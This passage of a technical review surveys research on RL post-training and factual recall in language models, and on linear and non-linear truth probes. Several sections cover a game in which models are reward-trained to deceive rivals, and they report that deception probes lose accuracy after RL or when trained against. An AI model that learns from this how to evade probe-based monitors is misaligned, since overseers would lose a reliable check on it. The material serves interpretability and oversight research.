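Yang and colleagues also took the Natural Questions test items that each model had answered wrongly under greedy decoding and counted how often the right answer appeared in 128 samples drawn before training. They then checked which of these questions the trained model answered correctly.

| Right answers in 128 samples before training | Answered correctly after training |
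|---|---|
| 0 | 6–13% |
| 9–16 | about 52% |
| 65 or more | about 84% |

Training fixed wrong answers far more often when the correct answer was already fairly likely than when it was rare. In the last group, greedy decoding failed even though more than half of the samples were correct. Either the correct answer had several wordings that split its probability, or the grader rejected a correct greedy answer. The model needs little or no new access to knowledge to get such questions right.

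The repairs in the first group are more surprising, since the trained model had never received a reward for those facts. But a model that gives no right answers in 128 samples may still have a small chance of giving one. An answer with a 1-in-200 chance is absent from 128 samples about half the time.

Some of these repairs may also be better guesses by a model that has learned what kind of answer the test requires. Asking the model about events that happened after its pretraining ended would show how often such guesses succeed.

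The probe in *Inside-Out* gave its top rank to some answers that the model never produced. If those answers aren't mostly guesses, training on other questions may also lead the model to produce some of them.

### Why the hardest training questions help most

To find out which questions drive the improvement, Yang and colleagues sorted the training questions from Natural Questions and TriviaQA by the same count and trained separate models on equally large groups. For each group they calculated

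share of the full gain = (accuracy with this group − starting accuracy) ÷ (accuracy with all the data − starting accuracy)

Training on questions for which none of 128 sampled answers was right recovered 83% of the full gain, although these questions made up about 18% of the training data. Training on questions with 3 to 64 right answers recovered 70%, and those with 65 or more, 31%. Training on a mixture of the first two groups recovered the full gain.

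These figures come from separate training runs and add up to 184%, so they aren't shares of one total. The paper's summary says the hardest questions "drive" 83% of the gain, but the other questions could also have produced most of it.

The formula for the advantage explains why easy questions contribute little. If a model is right 90% of the time, all five of its answers are right in 59% of groups, and those groups have no effect. On a hard question, most groups have no effect either, but when only one of the five answers is right, it gets a large advantage of +2.

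Right answers to hard questions also turn up during training more often than the count of zero suggests. The models went through the training questions eight times and wrote five answers to each question every time, for a total of 40 per question. A right answer with a 1-in-200 chance on each try would appear at least once for 18% of such questions, even if its probability never rose. It probably did rise, because the average reward on these questions climbed steadily from near zero throughout training.

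### A test with different kinds of fact

In *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*, Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025) largely closed the Harry Potter loophole by training and testing on different kinds of PopQA question. They trained on questions about directors, screenwriters, producers, authors and genres, and tested on questions about composers, parents, capitals and a few other relations.

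The researchers also estimated which facts appeared in the model's pretraining data by counting how often each question's subject and answer occur close together in Dolma, a large public collection of text. They never did for the 731 training questions, and did more than 100 times for each of the 208 test questions. Qwen3-8B had answered every question in both sets wrongly in three attempts.

After RL, the model answered 21 of the 208 test questions correctly (10.1%). After supervised training on the same training questions, it answered two correctly. A larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, reached 7.1% with RL and 0.6% with supervised training. The training facts can't have supplied the test answers directly, so the result is good evidence that RL improved access to facts the model had already stored. The improvement was limited, though, since the model still failed to recall about 90% of these often-mentioned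 facts.

However, the training reward went to any response that contained an accepted answer, and responses could run to 10,000 tokens, so a model could benefit from naming several candidates. If the researchers scored the test the same way, some of the 21 successes may be responses that happened to include the right answer among several guesses. Dolma is also only a proxy for Qwen's own training text.

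Zhang and colleagues then changed one part of the training at a time:

| Training method | When the model wrote new answers | Test questions right, of 208 |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | never (reference answers) | 2 |
| Rejection fine-tuning | once, before training | 5 |
| Rejection fine-tuning | for every batch | 20 |
| GRPO | once, before training | 7 |
| GRPO | once per pass through the data | 16 |
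| GRPO | before every update | 21 |

Training on freshly sampled answers made the most difference. GRPO also lowers the probability of wrong answers, which rejection fine-tuning doesn't, but this led to only one more question being answered correctly. In *Beyond Reasoning*, by contrast, rejection fine-tuning was well behind RL on Natural Questions, perhaps partly because Yang and colleagues resampled the answers only once per pass through the training data. On PopQA, the source of Zhang and colleagues' questions, rejection fine-tuning in *Beyond Reasoning* achieved two-thirds of RL's gain, so the two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest.

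An experiment on teaching new material also favours the access explanation. In *SE-Bench* (2026), a model wrote its training examples with software documentation in the prompt, then trained on them without it. The model stored the material after supervised training but scored zero after standard RL. Unlike the training in *Beyond Reasoning*, this RL used examples written under a different prompt from the one used in training, so the result doesn't show that RL can never add a fact.

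### Comparing released models layer by layer

Zhang and colleagues also compared pairs of released models, each with one instruction-tuned model and one trained to reason. On multiple-choice questions about medical codes, DeepSeek-V3 scored 54.1% and DeepSeek-R1 scored 77.8%. When prompted to recall the structure of the code system first, they scored 71.7% and 79.2%, respectively. For code 57.95, for example, a model can recall that codes beginning with 57 concern the bladder before it chooses "replacement of indwelling urinary catheter".

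The gap between V3 and R1 shrank from 23.7 points to 7.5, so V3 had evidently stored much of what it failed to use. But the prompt also made V3 write more before answering, and the two models' training differs in several ways, so the comparison can't show how much of R1's advantage comes from RL.

To look inside the models, the researchers took 100 medical codes and wrote a question and a true statement about each. They recorded the hidden state at the last token of each text and measured its cosine similarity to the base model's hidden state. The averages over all layers of Qwen2.5-32B were:

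| Version compared with the base model | Questions | Statements | Accuracy on medical codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned | 0.966 | 0.976 | 37.9% |
| Reasoning | 0.950 | 0.961 | 48.2% |
| Distilled | 0.808 | 0.892 | 37.5% |

The distilled version had learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. Zhang and colleagues conclude that post-training mainly changes how models process questions and leaves stored facts intact.

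The numbers are only weak evidence for this. In the reasoning model, questions and statements differ by 0.011, almost the same as in the instruction-tuned model, so the difference can't explain why the reasoning model recalls more. The distilled model's question states changed most, but its accuracy was the lowest of the three. Similarity can also stay near 1 when the states change in the one direction that matters for the answer. Testing whether the answers had become easier to read would require a probe fitted to separate right answers from wrong ones.

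### Training a model to reason about facts

In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) trained GPT-OSS-20B on TriviaQA. They let the model reason before it answered and rewarded only the final answer and its format. They scored the responses by exact match, which requires the same wording as a reference answer, and by an extracted score, for which another model first picks out the answer from the response.

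| Test | Exact match | Extracted answer |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 36.5% → 63.6% | 60.1% → 70.0% |
| Natural Questions | 6.0% → 18.2% | 30.7% → 34.9% |
| HotpotQA (combining facts) | 7.5% → 17.0% | 25.5% → 27.6% |
| SimpleQA | 1.8% → 3.3% | 3.5% → 4.1% |

On TriviaQA, the gain from RL is 27 points by exact match and 10 by the extracted score, so well over half of the exact-match gain reflects wording. Gains in the extracted score outside TriviaQA are small, and the one on SimpleQA isn't statistically significant. Supervised training on the model's own successful reasoning raised the extracted TriviaQA score to 63.8%, a gain about a third as large as RL's.

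Ma and Hewitt didn't find consistently better reasoning in the trained model. The text it generated grew only slightly, from an average of 94 tokens to 107, and the right answer often appeared earlier in it. The training may have improved direct recall as well as reasoning.

### What reasoning recovers without more training

Many recent models can answer with reasoning switched on or off. Switching it on leaves the weights unchanged, so any improvement comes from the extra computation.

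Calderon and colleagues tested whether reasoning helps models recall WikiProfile facts that they had encoded but couldn't recall directly. In models trained to reason, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of these facts. It recovered only 5% to 20% of the facts that the models hadn't encoded, which suggests that reasoning mostly helps models find stored facts. But the facts that failed the encoding test may also be harder to infer, so the comparison doesn't rule out that models inferred some of the answers.

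Reasoning helped most where direct recall was weakest. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall of encoded facts by 20.1 points for the least-visited Wikipedia pages and by 11.3 points for the most-visited. It raised GPT-5's recall by 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones, reducing the gap between them from 9 points to 2. Because a fact counts as known only if a model passes all four questions, some of the recovered facts may have needed just one more correct answer.

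Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, tried to explain why reasoning helps with questions that need no logical steps. They sampled up to 100 answers per question from Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B. Reasoning improved pass@k throughout, and the advantage often widened as *k* grew. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the advantage from training narrowed as *k* approached 256. The two studies used different models and sample limits, but reasoning seems to produce some correct answers that sampling without reasoning almost never does.

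Gekhman and colleagues tested two explanations on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The first is that generating more tokens gives the model more computation, regardless of their content. They replaced the reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy on a checked version of SimpleQA rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2%, compared with 27.9% with ordinary reasoning. On questions about entities, such as people and places, it rose from 45.7% to 55.4%, compared with 56.9% with ordinary reasoning.

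To check whether the model simply works better in its reasoning mode, the team also tried the phrase just once. The longer filler did better than the single phrase, which shows that the extra computation itself helps. On SimpleQA, however, the benefit declined after about 2,000 tokens.

The second explanation is that recalling related facts makes the answer easier to find. When asked to name the tenth king of Nepal, the model first listed the other nine. The researchers extracted such facts from the reasoning, removed any statement that linked the answer to the question, and gave the list to the model with reasoning switched off. The list improved pass@k more than meaningless filler of similar length did. Filler did nearly as well as real reasoning when the model gave one answer but worse over many samples, where the related facts closed most of the gap.

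False intermediate facts may lead to wrong final answers. On SimpleQA, 41.4% of final answers were right when all the recalled facts were true, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false. Hard questions produce more false facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller difference remained among answers to the same question.

### A gap closed in the weights or by extra computation

Training can change the weights so that the model recalls a fact at once, or the model can spend more computation on each question. Telling these apart requires four measurements of the same model:

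| | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Before RL | A | B |
| After RL | C | D |

C − A measures how much training changed direct recall, and B − A measures how much reasoning adds without further training. A study of an ordinary model and a reasoning model might compare A with D, which combines the two effects.

Yang and colleagues measured A and C, and also tried B by asking the original models to think step by step. Reasoning helped inconsistently and less than RL did, but these models had no special training in reasoning. Ma and Hewitt's TriviaQA results are 45.2% for A, 60.1% for B and 70.0% for D. If C were still about 45%, the training would have improved only the model's use of reasoning. If C were 55%, much of the improvement would be in direct recall.

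The distinction also matters in practice because better direct recall helps when a model mentions a fact in passing in a longer text, whereas reasoning takes time and computation for every question. Calderon and colleagues found that leading models needed reasoning to recall 10% to 20% of the facts tested.

### The missing probe measurement

All of these results compare outputs with other outputs. Literature searches found no study that measured the gap between a probe's score and the score of the model's answers before and after RL on correct answers. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* tracks both scores, but across pretraining checkpoints.

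This would be straightforward to measure on the open models that Yang and colleagues trained. *LUMOS* (2026) describes a suitable kind of probe, fitted at each layer on one right and one wrong answer per question. The probe would need refitting after RL. The paper reports the average probe score for right answers, which would also rise if the probe gave every answer a higher score, so K or AUC would be a safer measure.

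If RL only helps the model state answers it already encodes, K from the refitted probe should stay the same while K from the model's answer probabilities rises towards it. If both rise, training has also changed what the model encodes or how easily a probe can read it, and the gap between the two K values could stay the same even though the model's answers improved.

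## Deciding whether answers improved or the internal signal became harder to read

Any change in the gap is the difference between two other changes:

change in gap = change in internal score − change in output score

A narrower gap therefore means better answers only if the output score rose. If the internal score fell instead, the model may have lost information, or the probe may no longer detect it.

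### Which score moved

The table applies the rule to four comparisons between a smaller and a larger model. The logic results come from *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, the mythology results from Chelombitko and colleagues, and the TruthfulQA results from Park and colleagues. The last column shows each score's rise divided by the largest possible rise.

| Comparison | Probe | Output | Change in gap | Share of possible rise, probe / output |
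|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, Qwen3 0.6B → 8B (AUC, logit margin) | 0.964 → 0.989 (+0.025) | 0.887 → 0.980 (+0.093) | −0.068 | 69% / 82% |
| Mythology, Llama 3 1.2B → 8B (free generation) | 79% → 88% (+9) | 9% → 25% (+16) | −7 points | 43% / 18% |
| Mythology, Phi-4-mini → Phi-4 (free generation) | 83% → 86% (+3) | 20% → 31% (+11) | −8 points | 18% / 14% |
| TruthfulQA, Qwen3 4B → 14B (forced choice) | 78.7% → 85.8% (+7.1) | 56.5% → 71.6% (+15.1) | −8.0 points | 33% / 35% |

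In all four cases, the probe's score rose and the output score rose more, so a harder-to-read internal signal does not explain why the gaps narrowed.

It is less certain that the answers improved more than the probes, because a probe that starts at 0.964 can gain at most 0.036. Relative to how much each could improve, the Llama probe improved more than the answers did.

A change in the gap also combines the errors of four measurements. In the logic test, the 95% confidence interval for the gap is 0.057 to 0.096 at 0.6B and 0.000 to 0.019 at 8B, so the gap clearly shrank. In the mythology test, each model's gap is uncertain by 5 to 8 points, which is about as large as the change. A 7-point fall in one family would be weak evidence, but the gap fell in all five families.

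The grammar scores of Gemma 3 27B are a counterexample, since the gap narrowed after instruction tuning mostly because the probe's score, the higher of the two, fell. Researchers need to find out why a probe's score fell before they conclude that the model lost anything.

### What a low AUC means

A probe with an AUC near 0 still carries information about truth, because reversing the sign of its scores turns an AUC of *a* into 1 − *a*, so 0.02 becomes 0.98. An AUC of about 0.5 means that the probe's direction doesn't separate true from false, but another direction might. If a new probe fitted on suitable examples from the same model and condition also scores about 0.5, that suggests truth isn't linearly readable.

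Negation can make a probe rank false statements above true ones. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, found a truth direction in Qwen2.5-1.5B using only statements without the word "not". This direction had an AUC of 0.981 on new statements of that kind and 0.079 on negated ones. A direction calculated from both kinds reached 0.954 on the negated statements, so the model did encode whether they were true. In a test that mixed the two kinds equally, the two results could cancel out, giving an AUC near 0.5. Researchers should therefore report the AUC for each kind separately.

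The reversal can appear at some layers and not others. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, a probe for statements about cities in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was almost perfect from layer 4, but its AUC on the negated versions was close to 0 between layers 4 and 10. The reversal disappeared in the middle layers.

The researchers explain this with two directions, one that reverses when a statement is negated and a general one that doesn't. At layer 7, the reversing direction accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth, and the general one for about 10%. At layer 12, each accounted for about 33%, and the general direction dominated after that. Two models could therefore give opposite results at the same layer because this shift happens at a later layer in one of them.

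### A probe fitted only on truthful answers

A probe can also reverse because of the examples used to fit it. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows this with a game in which the prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should report the bit truthfully to an ally and give the opposite value to a rival.

| Who asks | True bit | Answer the game requires |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
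| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

If a researcher fits a truth probe only on the ally trials, the probe could be detecting either the true bit or the answer the model is required to give. The two are identical on those trials, so labeling the examples by either one would produce the same weights. Neither the existing data nor more ally trials can show which one the probe detects.

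On the rival trials, the labels for the truth and the required answer are opposites, so the probe's AUCs for the two add up to 1. An AUC of 0.006 for the truth is therefore an AUC of 0.994 for the required answer. If the model always gives the required answer, the probe may just be detecting what the model is about to say.

Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma-2-9B to play the game. Each trial used a new pair of letters for 0 and 1 so that a probe couldn't succeed by detecting a particular letter. After training, the model answered every rival falsely. A probe fitted on ally trials had an AUC of 0.006 on rival trials at the final layer, averaged over three training runs. A probe fitted on both kinds of trial had an AUC of 1.000.

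The mixed probe was fitted on about twice as many examples, including rival trials labeled with the true bit, so its advantage doesn't come only from separating the two labels. But it shows that the bit was still linearly readable in the model, even though the ally-fitted probe seemed to show otherwise.

But the prompt stated the bit, so the probe may have detected a copy of it retained from the prompt. Jayabahu tried a version in which the model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities. In a Gemma model instructed to deceive rivals, the mixed probe stayed at chance through layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, which suggests that the model computed the bit. However, no model deceived rivals reliably in this version, so it doesn't fully reproduce the main result.

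The same ambiguity can affect probes for factual knowledge. Gekhman and colleagues trained the probe in *Inside-Out* only on questions the model had answered correctly, so the true answer was also the model's own. The probe still ranked answers better than any of the output scores did, so it probably detected more than what the model would say. But if the probe's score fell after further training of the model, the cause would be unclear. Including questions the model answers wrongly, labeled with the right answers, would help separate the signal for the true answer from the signal for the model's own answer.

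### A frozen probe beside a refitted one

A refitted probe's score can change because the probe itself changed, whereas a frozen probe's score can change only because the hidden states did.

Jayabahu compared the two methods on Llama-3.1-8B using 15 versions of an instruction to deceive rivals, without changing the model's weights. Jayabahu fitted a probe on ally trials under one version, applied it unchanged to the other 14 as the frozen probe, and also refitted a probe for each of those 14. On rival trials, the refitted probes' AUCs ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, while the frozen probe's ranged from 0.875 to 1.000.

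For the version with the largest difference, both probes were perfect on held-out ally trials. On rival trials, the refitted probe had an AUC of 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986. Someone who looked only at the refitted probe might have concluded that the new wording made the truth undetectable, although it could still be detected with the old direction.

A frozen probe can also mislead. Jayabahu took a mixed probe from the game with a stated bit and applied it to the version where the model had to infer the bit. In a reward-trained Gemma model, the probe's AUC fell as low as 0.282, but refitted probes reached 1.000 by layer 24, so the frozen direction didn't fit the new task.

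| Frozen probe | Refitted probe | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | The signal is still readable in much the same direction |
| Near 0.5 | High | The signal has moved to another direction |
| Near 0 | High | The signal along the old direction has reversed |
| High | Low | The refitted probe has learned something other than truth, or had too few examples |
| Near 0.5 | Near 0.5 | The signal isn't linearly readable at this layer and token |

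Du and colleagues' results for factual statements in Llama, before and after instruction tuning, fit the first row.

Probes can also fail on material unlike the data used to fit them. Jayabahu cites work by Taufeeque and colleagues on four models trained with RL on checkable coding tasks. The deception probes remained effective on material like the training tasks, but their average AUC on other material fell to 0.376, even though the RL training never targeted the probes. The standard deviation was 0.261, so this average probably combines very different results. Training directly against a probe can also make it less informative.

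### Matching the models' behaviour

Jayabahu's results for Llama-3.1-8B at first seemed to show that training hides the truth in a way that instructions don't. In a simpler version of the game, where the model answered with the bit itself, an ally-fitted probe had an AUC of 0.000 on the reward-trained model. When the same base model was instructed to deceive rivals instead of being reward-trained, the AUC was 0.985 to 0.998.

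But the probe may have reversed because the trained model played the game more reliably. It gave every rival a false answer, while the instructed model did so in only 73.5% of rival trials and gave the right answer in 90.2% of ally trials.

To check this, Jayabahu compared the eight pairs of trained and instructed versions in which both versions answered every ally truthfully and every rival falsely. The pairs came from Gemma-2-9B and two sizes of Qwen2.5. The ally-fitted probe had an AUC of 0.000 for both versions in every pair, so the difference disappeared. Three tokens before the answer, the probe was less reversed in the trained versions than in the instructed ones, by 0.12 on average.

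A test that changed the hidden states gave a similar result. Jayabahu replaced the hidden state in a rival trial with the one from an ally trial and recorded how often the answer changed. In Llama, the answer changed in 99% to 100% of trials for the trained model and 50% to 61% for the instructed one. In the matched Gemma and Qwen models, the rates for the two versions were within 5 percentage points of each other.

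None of the matched pairs came from Llama, so the result doesn't rule out a real difference in that model. It shows only that the difference didn't recur in other families once behaviour was the same. The final-layer probe had an AUC of exactly 0.000 for both versions, so it also couldn't have shown whether one was more strongly reversed.

A study of factual answers could use the same kind of matching, comparing the probes on questions the model gets right both before and after training, and separately on questions it gets wrong both times. A change in the probe's score within either group can't come from a change in which answers are correct.

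### Other layers, tokens and tasks

A probe at one layer can fail while the information remains readable at another. In three reward-training runs on Llama, the AUC of Jayabahu's final-layer probe stayed at 1.000 until the model was answering at least 90% of rival trials falsely, then fell towards 0. In the middle layers, the AUC stayed between 0.86 and 1.000 throughout.

The best layer also depends on the task. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, probes for single facts worked from the early or middle layers, while probes for arithmetic and for counting items in a list worked only in later layers. Directions for one task often failed on a harder one, even at the same layer. A probe fitted on claims about how many of two cities are in a country had an AUC of 0.57 on lists of five cities, while a refitted probe reached 0.82 on the five-city lists.

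Telling the model to judge correctness changed some of these results. At layer 25, a probe fitted on two-operation calculations transferred poorly to statements about cities when the prompt contained only the statement, but its average AUC on those statements was 0.96 when the prompt included an instruction to judge correctness. If a tuned model evaluates statements even when it isn't told to, tuning could change how well a probe transfers without changing what the model has stored.

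The score also depends on which token is read. In Vicidomini's pairs, the true and false statements differ in one word near the end, followed by a full stop. Before the first layer, the hidden state at the full stop gave an AUC of 0.500, which is chance, because the token is the same in both statements. Without the full stop, the last token belongs to the word that differs, and the average AUC before the first layer was 0.534, so some of the score reflects which word appears.

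Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, tested probes on 16 models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters. In "The city of Riga is in Latvia", only the final word determines whether the statement is true, and a model doesn't necessarily carry that information forward to the full stop. Common binary probes that read only the last token transferred poorly to other topics, but a linear probe that searched every token for the most informative ones transferred better.

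They also added statements about invented places, medicines and words, which a model can't have learned to treat as true or false. Two-way probes often confidently labeled these true or false. This matters when comparing model sizes, because many real facts may be as unfamiliar to a small model as invented ones. A small model's low AUC may then mean it never stored the facts.

### Non-linear probes

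Information can be present in a form that no weighted sum can detect. Suppose a hidden state in Jayabahu's game contained just two numbers, one for who is asking (ally +1, rival −1) and one for the required answer (1 is +1, 0 is −1). The true bit is then 1 whenever their product is positive:

| Who asks | Required answer | Product | True bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | 1 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
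| −1 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | 1 |

Every weighted sum of the two numbers has an AUC of 0.5 for the true bit, but a probe that can multiply them predicts the bit perfectly. If a linear probe fails after training and a non-linear one still works, the information is still recoverable.

The example also shows a risk. The non-linear probe works out the true bit itself, so it could succeed even if the model holds only the two ingredients and never combines them. One control is to fit the same probe on a model with random weights, which has learned nothing. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* with three linear probes and one small neural network. On statements about animals, the probes' AUCs were between 0.50 and 0.58 for a randomised Llama-3.1-8B and 1.0 for the real one.

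Linear and non-linear probes gave similar results in the more capable models that Bao and colleagues tested, from Llama-2-13B-Chat upwards. This suggests that a linear probe is usually enough for simple factual statements. But Bao and colleagues didn't compare models before and after RL, which might change the form of the signal. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also leave open whether non-linear probes would transfer better.

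### Separate probes for the right answer and the model's answer

Park and colleagues fit two probes on the same hidden states to distinguish what is true from what the model will say. A knowledge probe predicts the correct option, and a prediction probe predicts the one the model will choose. In Llama 3.1 8B, the knowledge probe's accuracy on TruthfulQA rose steadily through the layers, while the prediction probe's rose later and more sharply.

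The average angle between the two probes' directions was 60° to 80° in the middle layers and approached 90° in the later layers, about the angle expected between random directions. The angle tended to be wider on tests where the probe and the model disagreed more often. Across eight tests, the rank correlation was 0.98 for Llama and 0.62 for Qwen2.5 7B, though the Qwen result wasn't statistically significant.

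Fitting both probes before and after training would help explain why the gap narrowed. If the model uses its knowledge better after training, the knowledge probe should stay accurate and the model's choices should agree with the probe more often. Two sizes of Qwen3 show this pattern on TruthfulQA, where agreement rose from 60% at 4B to 76% at 14B and the knowledge probe also became more accurate.

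This method is less reliable for strong models because the two probes' labels differ only on questions the model gets wrong. Qwen3 4B got 43.5% of the TruthfulQA questions wrong, and Qwen3 14B got 28.4% wrong. On ARC-Challenge, a test of school science, Qwen2.5 7B got only 9% wrong. With so few questions separating the labels, a knowledge probe may learn to predict the model's choice instead of the correct answer, which would make the gap look smaller than it is. Giving each model's probe the same proportion of wrongly answered questions would make the comparison fairer.

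### Changing the hidden state to test a direction

To test whether the model uses what a probe reads, researchers change the hidden state along the probe's direction and see whether the answer changes. Park and colleagues' method, called KAPPA, makes the smallest change that gives the prediction probe the same scores as the knowledge probe:

h′ = h + W(WᵀW)⁻¹(k − m)

Here h is the hidden state, W contains the prediction probe's weights for each option, and k and m are the lists of scores from the knowledge and prediction probes. If the prediction probe scores options A and B at 2.0 and 1.0, and the knowledge probe scores them at 0.5 and 1.5, the change replaces the first pair of scores with the second and pushes the model towards B. The researchers could also amplify the change.

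The table shows the results on TruthfulQA when they changed six layers. The last column is calculated from the accuracies.

| Model | Answers before | Answers after | Knowledge probe | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.7% | 73.5% | 76.3% | 86% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 58.8% | 64.1% | 80.1% | 25% |
| Qwen3 4B | 56.5% | 61.4% | 78.7% | 22% |
| Qwen3 14B | 71.6% | 77.7% | 85.8% | 43% |

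The change affects the answers, so the prediction probe's directions influence what the model says. This doesn't prove that the model could have used the knowledge signal by itself. The knowledge probe was trained on labeled answers, and KAPPA writes that probe's output into the hidden state. Accuracy would rise even if the model had no mechanism of its own for turning that signal into an answer.

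Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested truth directions more directly. They shifted the hidden state just before the word that determines whether a statement is true, then measured whether the correct word became more probable relative to a random word of the same length. They needed this comparison because a large enough shift can change the probability of almost any word. Shifting along their own probe's direction had a specific effect of 0.44 standard deviations, compared with 0.16 for shifting along the difference between the average true and false states.

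A probe's accuracy doesn't predict how strongly its direction affects the answers. In Jayabahu's reward-trained Gemma, shifts along the mixed probe's direction made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful, even though the probe read the bit perfectly. If a shift has no effect, the model may encode the information without using it, or it may use the information along another direction.

### Whether truth becomes easier to read in larger models

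*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) gave early evidence for linear truth directions. According to *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, it found that these directions worked across topics and sentence structures, but examined only particular layers. Later work has compared more model sizes.

Vicidomini tested 14 models on 250 pairs of true and false statements. He used an ordinary linear probe and also the single direction along which the hidden states of each pair differed most. He separately measured how many of 200 facts each model could complete correctly.

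| Model | Facts completed | Single direction (AUC) | Linear probe (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 28% | 0.705 | 0.762 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 32% | 0.792 | 0.854 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 38% | 0.831 | 0.882 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, instruction-tuned | 40% | 0.844 | 0.883 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 36% | 0.690 | 0.831 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 42% | 0.785 | 0.903 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 36% | 0.777 | 0.875 |
| Gemma 2 2B, instruction-tuned | 34% | 0.876 | 0.883 |

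Truth became easier to read with size in both Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2, which agrees with Wu and Wei's results for models of up to 72 billion parameters. Part of the reason is that the larger models know more of the facts. Suppose a probe perfectly separated the share *k* of facts that a model can complete and guessed on the rest. It would then be guessing only when it compared two statements about unknown facts, which gives

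AUC = 1 − (1 − k)² ÷ 2

For Qwen2.5, this rose from 0.74 at 0.5B to 0.81 at 3B. The real probe's score rose from 0.76 to 0.88, so the extra facts the model could complete account for only slightly more than half of the increase. The rest may come from facts the models encoded but didn't produce, or from a clearer signal. The completion test allowed only eight tokens, so it probably missed some facts the models could have stated.

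In Gemma, the single direction's AUC rose by 0.099 after instruction tuning, while the linear probe's rose by only 0.008. Tuning seems to have concentrated the signal along one direction without making much more information available. A study that used only the single direction would therefore report a large improvement in the internal score.

A method that needs no fitted weights is also more accurate on larger models. *Training-free Truthfulness Detection via Sparse MLP Value Vectors* (2025) reads activity in the feed-forward part of each layer, which processes each token separately. The method's accuracy rose from 70.3% to 78.4% between the 2B and 9B versions of Gemma 2, and from 66.0% to 70.2% between the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2. At every size tested, it also beat a baseline that used the models' output probabilities.

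Bao and colleagues asked whether more capable models use the same direction for statements with and without "not". They fitted probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions, counting any AUC above 0.5 as a success.

| Model | Topics on which the probes transferred |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base and chat | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B, base and chat | 4 of 6 |
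| Llama-3.1-8B, base and instruct | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, base | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, instruct | 6 of 6 |

The count rises with size within each generation, but Llama-3.1-8B matches the larger Llama-2-13B, so training matters too. The threshold of 0.5 is lenient, since an AUC of 0.51 counts as a success, and it treats an AUC of 0.05 as a failure even though that carries far more information. Bao and colleagues also tested each model at a single layer. For Llama-3.1-8B this was layer 12, where the instruction-tuned version's general truth direction is only beginning to dominate. Testing every layer would show whether the smaller models lack a common direction or form it later.
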